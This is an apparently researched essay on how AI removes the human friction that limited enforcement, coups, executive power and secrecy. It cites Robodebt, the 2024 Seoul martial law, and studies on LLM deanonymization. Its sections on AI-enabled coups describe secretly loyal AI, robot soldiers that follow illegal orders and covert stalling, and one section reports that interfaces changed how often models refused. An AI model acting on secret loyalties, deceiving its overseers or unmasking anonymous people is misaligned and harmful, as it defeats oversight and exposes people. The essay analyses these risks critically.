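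People who received a letter had to prove that their reports had been right, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the computer spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone was on benefits with no income for half a year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The computer would average the A$26,000 total to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat that as unreported income for the time they were on benefits, and demand repayment of money they had been entitled to.

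In 2021, a judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow the scheme's income averaging, and the Commission found that cabinet was misled about this when it approved the scheme. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

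Before 2016, a staff member who contacted an employer would have seen that the person in the example had earned nothing while on benefits. Those checks limited how many debts the agency could pursue and kept it from claiming debts that didn't exist. Fresno, whose fines had reached wealthy homeowners, gave up its program within months. Robodebt's averaging lasted until November 2019, and its letters went to people with less money and influence, who had to dispute a calculation they often couldn't see.

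### Who gains from cheap enforcement

Expensive enforcement also leaves victims without help. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) notes that police detect crime at low rates in many communities. It discusses searches that start from the details of a crime and look for a match, such as DNA matching or facial recognition on video of a robbery. These searches can be set up so that the police learn nothing about anyone until they very probably have the right person. This can be less intrusive than having detectives question everyone who lives nearby.

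Speed cameras reduce road deaths and injuries by 20 to 37%, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. In a survey described in CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention*, 95% of drivers knew about the cameras, and 76% of those said they had slowed down because of them. A speeding driver gets one ticket per pass, which avoids the problem of 500 tickets. It is hard to argue that drivers whose lives the cameras saved would have been better off with fewer checks.

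Because officers are scarce, they also have to choose whom to punish. If almost every car on a road is speeding, an officer can lawfully stop any of them, and the choice may depend on the driver's race or the state of the car. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this kind of bias by holding everyone to the same standard. Automated lending did something similar for Black-owned businesses during the pandemic by taking some biased people out of the decision. Whoever writes the software can still build in a bias, for example by choosing where the cameras go, but that choice is easier to examine than an officer's impression of a passing car.

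*Filtered Dragnets* nevertheless argues that these searches are dangerous because they detect crime too well. A legal code that forbids things most people do becomes much harsher when the police can catch everyone, and a government that wants to punish a particular person will nearly always find a reason. Enforcing the rules evenly makes this harshness worse for the public as a whole but can reduce it over time, because a rule that annoys everyone may not last. Fresno loosened its rule after one summer. A rule that falls mostly on people without influence, as Robodebt did, can last much longer.

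### AI enforcement in 2025 and 2026

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and alert an officer to any match. According to the force's own annual report, the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, and officers made 962 arrests. There were ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but they are a reason to investigate. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of vans with these cameras from 10 to 50.

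No number of officers could memorize thousands of faces and check them against 3 million strangers, so the old friction almost entirely prevented this kind of search. Police still need officers to make the arrests, which limits how far the system can go, but as in China, better information gives those officers more to do.

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. At half an hour per account, about ten people could read 50,000 accounts in a year, so the department could have done this by hand if it had thought the work important enough. Rereading the accounts every month would take more than a hundred people. AI makes this repeated checking cheap, as it does for the purchased personal data that Amodei did not want his company's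 models to analyze.

An officer can check on the spot whether a face belongs to a wanted person by looking at an ID. Whether a post supports a terrorist group is open to interpretation, and the 52 programmers couldn't agree even on how to count speeding. An official who read only a few accounts would have to decide what counts as support in each case. Software applies one interpretation to every account, and a student whose post it misclassifies could lose the right to stay in the country.

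## Orders that need many willing people

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that night, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. He left office the following August.

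Surveillance helps a ruler find people to punish, but someone still has to carry out the punishment, and that person can refuse, stall or resign. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to hide a dangerous defect needs engineers and accountants to go along with it. If AI agents did those jobs, the chief executive wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

### When one refusal is enough

Suppose an unlawful plan needs *n* people, each independently refuses with probability *q*, and a single refusal stops it. The plan goes ahead with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 5% of people would refuse, a plan that needs ten people goes ahead about 60% of the time, and one that needs fifty goes ahead about 8% of the time.

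Real refusals are usually weaker than this because leaders can replace people. Nixon needed one evening to find someone to carry out the order that Richardson and his deputy had refused. Whether people refuse also depends on what they expect others to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A refusal should therefore matter most when the person controls a step that nobody else can quickly take over, or when others are likely to refuse too.

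### Seoul, December 3, 2024

At 10:27 p.m. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping lawmakers from meeting. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader uses illegal means to paralyze the other branches of the state.

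*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what several officers did that night. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because the unit wouldn't say clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters landed at 11:40 p.m. The Defense Ministry later gave Kim a medal for delaying them by 42 minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Assembly voted to lift martial law at 1:02 a.m., so the delay left the troops 82 minutes to stop the vote instead of about two hours.

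Yoon's side also wanted the servers of the National Election Commission. All seven lawyers in the military counterintelligence command's legal office objected that seizing them would be illegal. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops, although others did. Soldiers hesitated when citizens blocked them with their bare hands. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the paratroopers had grown up with films and novels about the country's earlier military rule.

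The most senior officers mostly obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison for sending the troops and organizing teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yoon had already been sentenced to life in prison, and his case went to an appeals court.

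Yoon's circle had also met refusals before that night. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had refused an order to attack the sites from which North Korea was launching balloons loaded with trash. But there were other ways to provoke a confrontation. In December 2026 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence to 23 years for having drones flown into Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

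It is hard to tell afterwards who really refused. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to remove lawmakers from the building. Won credits him with telling his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge, and the Defense Ministry gave him a medal. In August 2026 a second team of special prosecutors indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports their case that he had sent his men toward the Assembly with batons and blank ammunition and didn't withdraw them when the order to remove lawmakers came. Cho's lawyers say he thought it was an unannounced drill and kept his men back on purpose, and the first special prosecutor had accepted roughly that version.

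After the plan failed, every officer had a reason to describe delay as resistance, though some might have blamed the same delay on bad traffic if the plan had succeeded.

Kim Moon-sang's refusal is the clearest example. The helicopters couldn't fly without his clearance, and the 42-minute delay mattered because the constitution let the Assembly vote to end martial law.

### When ordinary staff went along

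Won concedes that many of the worst atrocities happened because people lower down carried out orders from the top. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 1992) describes a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion had orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it, and none faced serious punishment. The battalion still killed at least 1,500 people that day.

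That is two to four times the refusal rate in the example above, but the refusals didn't save the village, because any man in the battalion could take another's place. The men who refused also did nothing to stop the others.

Counts of coups come closest to measuring how often refusal works. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Refusal therefore defeated at most about half of them, and some of the failures may have had other causes, such as bad planning. The list also leaves out every plot that its leaders dropped because they couldn't find enough willing officers. I'd guess that refusal prevents more coups this way than it defeats once they are attempted, but abandoned plots leave few records.

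Coup leaders don't always need many people, either. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the army only had to stay out of the way. People who hesitate help whichever side is already acting. In Seoul that was partly the lawmakers, and in Ghana it was the plotters.

### Replacing the soldiers

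Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. The AI they describe surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and controls robots that can replace soldiers. They expect the largest AI company to have around 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. A human brain may use between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run 1 million to 10 billion AI workers.

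A leader could openly make such a workforce loyal to himself alone. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then follow some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an army while working for the head of the company that built it. Today an executive who wanted this would need many engineers to help or fail to notice. If AI systems did the development, the executive might need none of them, and each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next.

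A small group could also keep the strongest AI systems to itself and use them to hack into military robots or plan a more conventional takeover. These routes reinforce each other. For example, an executive with private access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

Recruiting from a human army is also dangerous, because a plotter who sounds out a colonel may be arrested the next day. If he had his own copy of the army's software, he could ask it the same question in a thousand different ways and learn how the other copies would respond. Fifty copies of one model are also unlikely to make fifty independent decisions, so they count as roughly one person in the formula above.

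Davidson and colleagues accept that militaries will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but they think competition or a crisis could rush the decision to adopt them, and that automating part of an army might be enough for a coup. I'm less sure of the second claim. Ten soldiers were enough in Ghana because the others stood aside. We don't know whether human soldiers would stand aside for robots, and in Seoul some didn't stand aside even for their own commanders.

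The evidence for secret loyalties is also early. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their own aims, but they describe the deception as basic and easy to discover as of April 2025. They don't estimate the probability of a coup.

### A president and three million employees

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that a US president could gain much more power without a coup or superhuman AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, writes that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

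Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms, four of which widen what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, which used to end. Constant AI-enabled attacks could keep an emergency going indefinitely.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Agencies choose which violations to pursue because they can't pursue them all. Software could flag every visa overstay, and a president might claim that his duty to execute the law requires acting on each one.
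- **Information dominance.** The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech. The cost of producing messages did, and AI removes most of it.
- **The national security black box.** Military AI that nobody can fully explain, inside programs that the public can't see, may finish an operation before Congress hears of it.

The fifth mechanism is control over the executive branch, which has nearly 3 million civilian employees. Rozenshtein imagines training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then routing every memo and recommendation through it. The president would in effect have an opinion even on matters they had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

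In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. Rozenshtein says the team used Meta's Llama 2 model to judge whether the employees' work was critical. But he later told Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, that he didn't know how far that effort got.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubts that the US government is competent to build such a system in the next few years. He adds that a president's preferences may be too unstable to train on, and that agencies deliberate partly to discover facts the president doesn't know. Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than the existing chain of human staff does, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter. He expects routine decisions to come first. An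 agency could run every asylum application through a scoring model, and a new president could make the model stricter or more lenient.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks the larger gain in power would come from information moving up to the president. He proposes agents that each draw on one stream of government data and report to a single interface in the Oval Office. These agents are easier to build than a model of one person's opinions, and they would also let a president catch staff who had been counting on him not to know.

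*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons for human staff to refuse unlawful orders: the law protects federal employees who refuse, a later administration might prosecute those who comply, and staff have their own moral commitments. An AI system has none of these reasons by default. The five South Korean commanders now in prison are a warning to the next general who receives such an order, but the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system.

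Rozenshtein separates practical limits from constitutional ones too sharply, though, because a constitution takes effect partly through staff who can refuse. In Seoul the two kinds of limit worked together. The military lawyers cited the law when they refused, and the troops left the Assembly after a vote that the constitution provided for.

### Discretion moved before AI arrived

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide how, or whether, to apply a rule. Front-line staff had already lost much of it to earlier computer systems. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials once judged each case themselves. Later they filled in screens that steered the decision, and eventually the computer decided nearly every case. The remaining discretion belonged to the people who designed the system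 and turned the law into code.

Under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, a computer replaced the caseworkers who used to check each debt, so nobody handled a file long enough to object or refuse. Government lawyers had objected in 2014, but there were few of them and their superiors could overrule them all at once.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect more capable AI to carry this further, because it can make judgments that older software had to leave to people. They also report a field evaluation that gives reason to expect delay, in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the results.

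Companies have had a more mixed experience. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied American and European manufacturers. Plant managers tended to have more freedom to make decisions when software gave them better information about production. Plant managers and workers tended to have less freedom in firms with internal networks, which make it easier to ask headquarters. These are mostly correlations, but they fit the idea that people decide for themselves when finding the answer is easier than asking the boss.

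AI can give lower-level staff more discretion or less. A chatbot that explains the regulations to a clerk could let the clerk settle cases that used to go to a supervisor. Rozenshtein's presidential model would make asking the boss almost effortless, and would also require it.

Rozenshtein compares AI with the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln send battlefield orders from Washington. General George McClellan could still ignore them.

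### What resistance also protects

Staff can block good orders as easily as bad ones. In 2015, after the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licenses. A judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies began issuing licenses. Couples in the county were able to exercise their right to marry because Davis, like the policemen at Józefów, was replaceable.

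Many officials resist for worse reasons than conscience. The village officials in Andhra Pradesh who padded work records used their independence to steal, and the state reduced theft by limiting that independence. Other staff are slow. Goldsmith points out that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and that presidents since Jefferson have tried to bring it under control. If civil servants can quietly block a policy that won an election, voters have less say than they think. O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about AI in the executive branch, also see benefits in a president who can carry out his program.

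Rozenshtein responds by asking readers to imagine a president they oppose holding the same power. He also thinks the balance among the president, Congress and the bureaucracy reflects what the public wants better than a single election does. Goldsmith replies that "dictatorship" is the wrong word if the AI obeys the law and the president is elected.

I think openness matters more here than either of them allows. Davis refused in public, so a judge could order her to issue the licenses and jail her when she didn't. Kim Moon-sang asked what the helicopters were for, and if the mission had been legitimate, someone could have told him in a sentence. An official who quietly ignores a lawful order gives nobody a chance to judge the reason. Automation would help prevent that, but it would also remove the person who asks what the flight is for.

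South Korea has chosen to make refusal easier. In November 2025 the government announced plans to end the rule that officials must follow even improper orders (Hwang, 2025, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*). By June 2026 the Defense Ministry was reviewing ways to let soldiers question orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang, 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

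### Could the software refuse?

Chatbots already refuse some requests, so developers could in principle train AI systems to refuse the orders that a good officer would refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. In it, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a plan requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether power is gained through a fair process, stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and is used openly.

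Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse openly, without deceiving people or sabotaging the work. Some of the most useful resistance in Seoul was less honest. A lieutenant colonel told to drag out lawmakers responded passively, and if Cho's lawyers are right, he held his men by a bridge and let his commander think they were coming. An AI system under these rules could refuse to clear the helicopters, but it couldn't pretend to be looking for the form, so its commander would know at once that he had to find another way. That is a loss, but software that secretly stalls when it disagrees would be hard for anyone to trust, including an elected government with a lawful order.

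An AI system may also not know enough to refuse. Davidson and colleagues note that people could feed it false information, and that a plotter with a powerful AI adviser could search for the legal argument most likely to persuade it. Goldsmith and Rozenshtein discuss "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful actions. Rozenshtein thinks the idea makes sense but that how to build it is much less obvious, and the rules for government AI that might require it are a separate problem.

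The strongest objection is that training a model to refuse gives the company that trained it a veto over the state. A colonel's refusal is one person's decision, which a court can examine later, but every copy of a model may refuse, according to principles that a private firm wrote and can rewrite. Voters never chose Anthropic to decide which government plans are legitimate. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in February 2026, over limits on the use of its models, was about roughly this question, although Anthropic was enforcing contract terms rather than relying on the model to refuse.

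The strength of the veto depends on whether the government can buy from someone else. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, its refusal could stop a coup, but also a policy that voters wanted. With several suppliers of similar quality, a government that is refused can go to the next in line, as Nixon did. It may not even need a willing supplier. Rozenshtein points out that because Meta's Llama model is openly available, Meta couldn't have refused to let the government use it to sort federal employees' emails.

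## Scattered records, anonymity and official secrets

Institutions keep secrets mostly by limiting who knows them and by holding more documents than any outsider could read. Ordinary people's privacy relies on facts about them being scattered across dozens of places, where hardly anyone has had a reason to spend weeks collecting them. AI weakens that privacy by making the collecting much faster. It could strengthen institutional secrecy by replacing staff who might have talked, or weaken it by reading the documents.

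### Practical obscurity

A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three brothers after they died but withheld those of the fourth, Charles. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled for the FBI in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*.

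The reporters wanted Medico's rap sheet, a list of his arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI had compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people from reports by police forces across the country. Anyone could have found many of the same facts by visiting the right courthouse. But the Court saw a "vast difference" between records that turn up after a diligent search of courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information." It used the phrase "practical obscurity" for the privacy that public records have because they are scattered and hard to find, which the summary would take away.

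The Court reasoned that the Freedom of Information Act exists so that citizens can check on their government, and that Medico's record would teach them little about any agency. The reporters could fairly reply that they wanted the record because of the defense contracts. But the Court's distinction is useful because it favors obscurity for private people and openness for officials.

The ruling only interprets an exemption in a disclosure law, so it left the FBI free to build the file. It didn't stop Hamilton County from putting traffic tickets online about nine years later, and it doesn't bind private companies. Someone with an AI agent may not need the FBI's summary, because the agent can assemble one from the scattered original records.

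### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

By 1940 Dutch municipalities kept records of every resident's name, address, family and religion, and used them for routine administration. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered Jews to register separately and threatened to imprison those who did not. Nearly everyone complied, probably in part because the town hall already had their religion on file. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of registers, designed an identity card, with a photograph and fingerprints, that was very hard to forge. Amsterdam's municipal statisticians drew the Germans a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents.

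The Germans and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 people they had registered as fully Jewish in the Netherlands. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), compare this death rate of about 73% with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France, and argue that the Dutch registration system helps to explain the gap. In March 1943, eight months after the deportations had begun, a resistance group blew up part of the Amsterdam registry. The attack destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed twelve people for it.

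Other historians think the registers mattered less. The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government with strong SS influence, while the German army ran Belgium and northern France. The country was also flat and crowded, with no neutral neighbor to escape to. Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), found that survival varied widely between Dutch towns. He attributes much of this variation to how fiercely the local German security police hunted for people in hiding.

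Every town had a register, so Croes's finding shows that registers can't be the whole explanation. For the same reason, it can't show how much they added to the national death rate. Comparing three countries can't settle that question either, because they differ in half a dozen ways. The registers clearly made the first step easier, which was finding out who was Jewish and where they lived. The later steps still required police, trains and people willing to look away.

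The municipalities had collected all of this for ordinary reasons, before anyone wanted to misuse it. An agent that can compile a similar list from social media, donations and membership pages makes the same misuse possible even where no municipality has kept one.

### Naming an anonymous writer

People who post under a made-up name often reveal enough to be identified, though many assume that nobody will go to the trouble. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender single out about 87% of Americans. This is less surprising given that 40,000 ZIP codes, 29,000 possible birth dates and two genders give about 2.3 billion combinations, several times the US population. The hard part was noticing such clues in years of rambling posts and then finding the person they fit.

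Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave that work to an AI agent. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they knew the right answers. They removed names, links and handles, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts and a web search tool. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name 86. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. An FBI agent cost $50 an hour in the tracking estimates, so $6 would pay for about seven minutes of an FBI agent's time.

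These were easy targets, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding. In a second experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. When they set it to be right 90% of the time, the share it found fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

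Removing names does little to keep people anonymous. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews using facts about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The best models named 47 to 48% of the subjects. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had identified, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so anyone who could read the search log would also have it.

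The people behind the artificial interviews all had web pages about them. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymized form, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, but it is a useful corrective to the 48%.

By late 2026 the strongest models could often identify an anonymous author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their best test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The organizers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer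 55% of the time. It also named the user behind 31% of new Reddit comments, while a model released less than two months earlier managed 17%. According to studies that Desai and colleagues cite, models in 2025 could recognize famous authors but struggled with less popular ones.

The model's stated confidence can help anyone using these guesses to harass or sue someone decide which ones to trust. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. The recorded cost of the author-naming experiments was $2,709, excluding some runs, so a single guess probably costs well under a dollar.

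The risk of being identified depends on how much someone has already published. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. It also correctly attributed every story by fiction writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by those with no profile there. Someone whose only public writing is one anonymous complaint is still fairly safe from this method.

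The defenses are weak. Having another AI rewrite the text cut Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. This worked better on private peer reviews, where accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%. Refusals depended on the interface. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they sent the same comments through the API.

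Some of those who lose anonymity deserve to, such as blackmailers and companies that post fake reviews of their rivals. But police could already justify spending hours on a blackmailer. In the cost-benefit model, the new searches come from people who would pay $5 for an answer but not $500, such as an author angry about a rejected paper, an ex-partner, or an employer curious about a job applicant's politics.

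### Purchased data and the Anthropic dispute

Governments can do the same with records that people never chose to publish. Data brokers sell phone location histories under a device number instead of a name, but a phone that is usually at one address at night and another on weekdays is easy to link to a person. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

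In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The case concerned records the government had demanded, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The main statute limits what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but not what a broker may sell after collecting it from a weather app. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT argue in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with a brief in Anthropic's case, that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. In 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not.

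Defenders of the purchases correctly point out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records. But a person's own government, unlike an advertiser, has the power to arrest them.

This gap is at the center of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If he were right, Anthropic's ban on such surveillance would not have ruled out any lawful use. But buying the records is legal, as Amodei had pointed out, so "any lawful use" would include assembling them into a file on anyone.

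The Department's second argument was that a supplier shouldn't choose the missions of a military that depends on its software. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may pick its contractors. He objected to its threats to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

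Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26. According to the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared the risk on March 3. Three days later, the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had already signed its own deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

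Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't inspect them as it would hardware.

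The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a narrower designation under a 2018 procurement security law. On September 25 a panel upheld it by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court probably would, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

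Neither case will settle whether the government may use AI to analyze purchased records. The judges have ruled on retaliation and procurement. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would still be free to do the analysis with another company's model, so a contract clause is a poor substitute for the labor that used to limit such work.

### How many people can keep a secret

Leaks, like refusals to obey, become less likely as the number of people involved falls. Suppose each of *N* insiders has a probability *p* of revealing a secret in any given year. The chance that it comes out within *t* years is

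P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret that 1,000 people share has a 63% chance of leaking within a year, and one that 50 people share has a 5% chance.

The model is based on the assumptions that everyone has the same *p*, that it never changes, that people decide independently, and that one leak is enough, all of which can be wrong. A small group usually consists of people the leader trusts, so its *p* is lower. Reporters also ignored some real leaks because the leaker had no documents. Insiders who work together tend to make similar moral judgments, so their decisions aren't independent. If half of all secrets trouble nobody, so that *p* is zero, and the other half trouble people enough to make *p* 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 insiders leaks within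 a year drops from 63% to 43%.

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, used a related model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test whether famous conspiracy theories were plausible. He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials left Black men untreated for decades. Using assumptions that favored the conspirators, he estimated *p* at about four in a million per person per year. Even so, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would very probably have come out in under four years. A plot could include at most 2,521 people to have a good chance of lasting five years, and fewer than 125 to have a good chance of lasting a century.

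| Insiders | Years | Chance of a leak, *p* = 0.001 | Chance of a leak, Grimes's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 10 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% | 4% |

The two columns are far apart partly because Grimes counted everyone who might have known. For PRISM he used about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, and dividing one leaker among so many people makes each of them look very unlikely to leak. His sample also can't include secrets that never came out, which biases his estimate in the other direction. Neither column is therefore a reliable forecast. The model is still useful for showing that *N* and *t* count equally, so halving the number of insiders lets a secret last twice as long at the same risk.

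AI can cut *N* sharply. If software did the work of 950 of those 1,000 insiders, the first-year chance of a leak would fall from 63% to 5%. AI could also lower *p* by making leakers easier to identify. An employer hunting for the author of an anonymous tip has a staff list and years of everyone's emails, which makes the task much easier than the one Desai and colleagues set. Giving Fable 5.2 the public list of ICML reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of reviews from 55% to 76%. If fear of exposure cut *p* from 0.001 to 0.0002, the first-year chance of a leak among 1,000 insiders would be only 18%, so ordinary people's loss of anonymity would make institutions more secretive.

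A leak may also reveal more than it used to. Hundreds of journalists spent about a year on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from a law firm that set up offshore companies, before publishing in 2016. A newsroom with a few reporters and good software could now attempt a similar investigation, and a leaker needn't know which files matter.

### Reading the government's own files

Most evidence of what institutions have done wrong is in files that aren't strictly secret but that nobody has time to read. For example, until 1948, American courts enforced clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house. A 2021 California law requires counties to find these clauses and strike them out, and Santa Clara County alone has more than 24 million deed documents.

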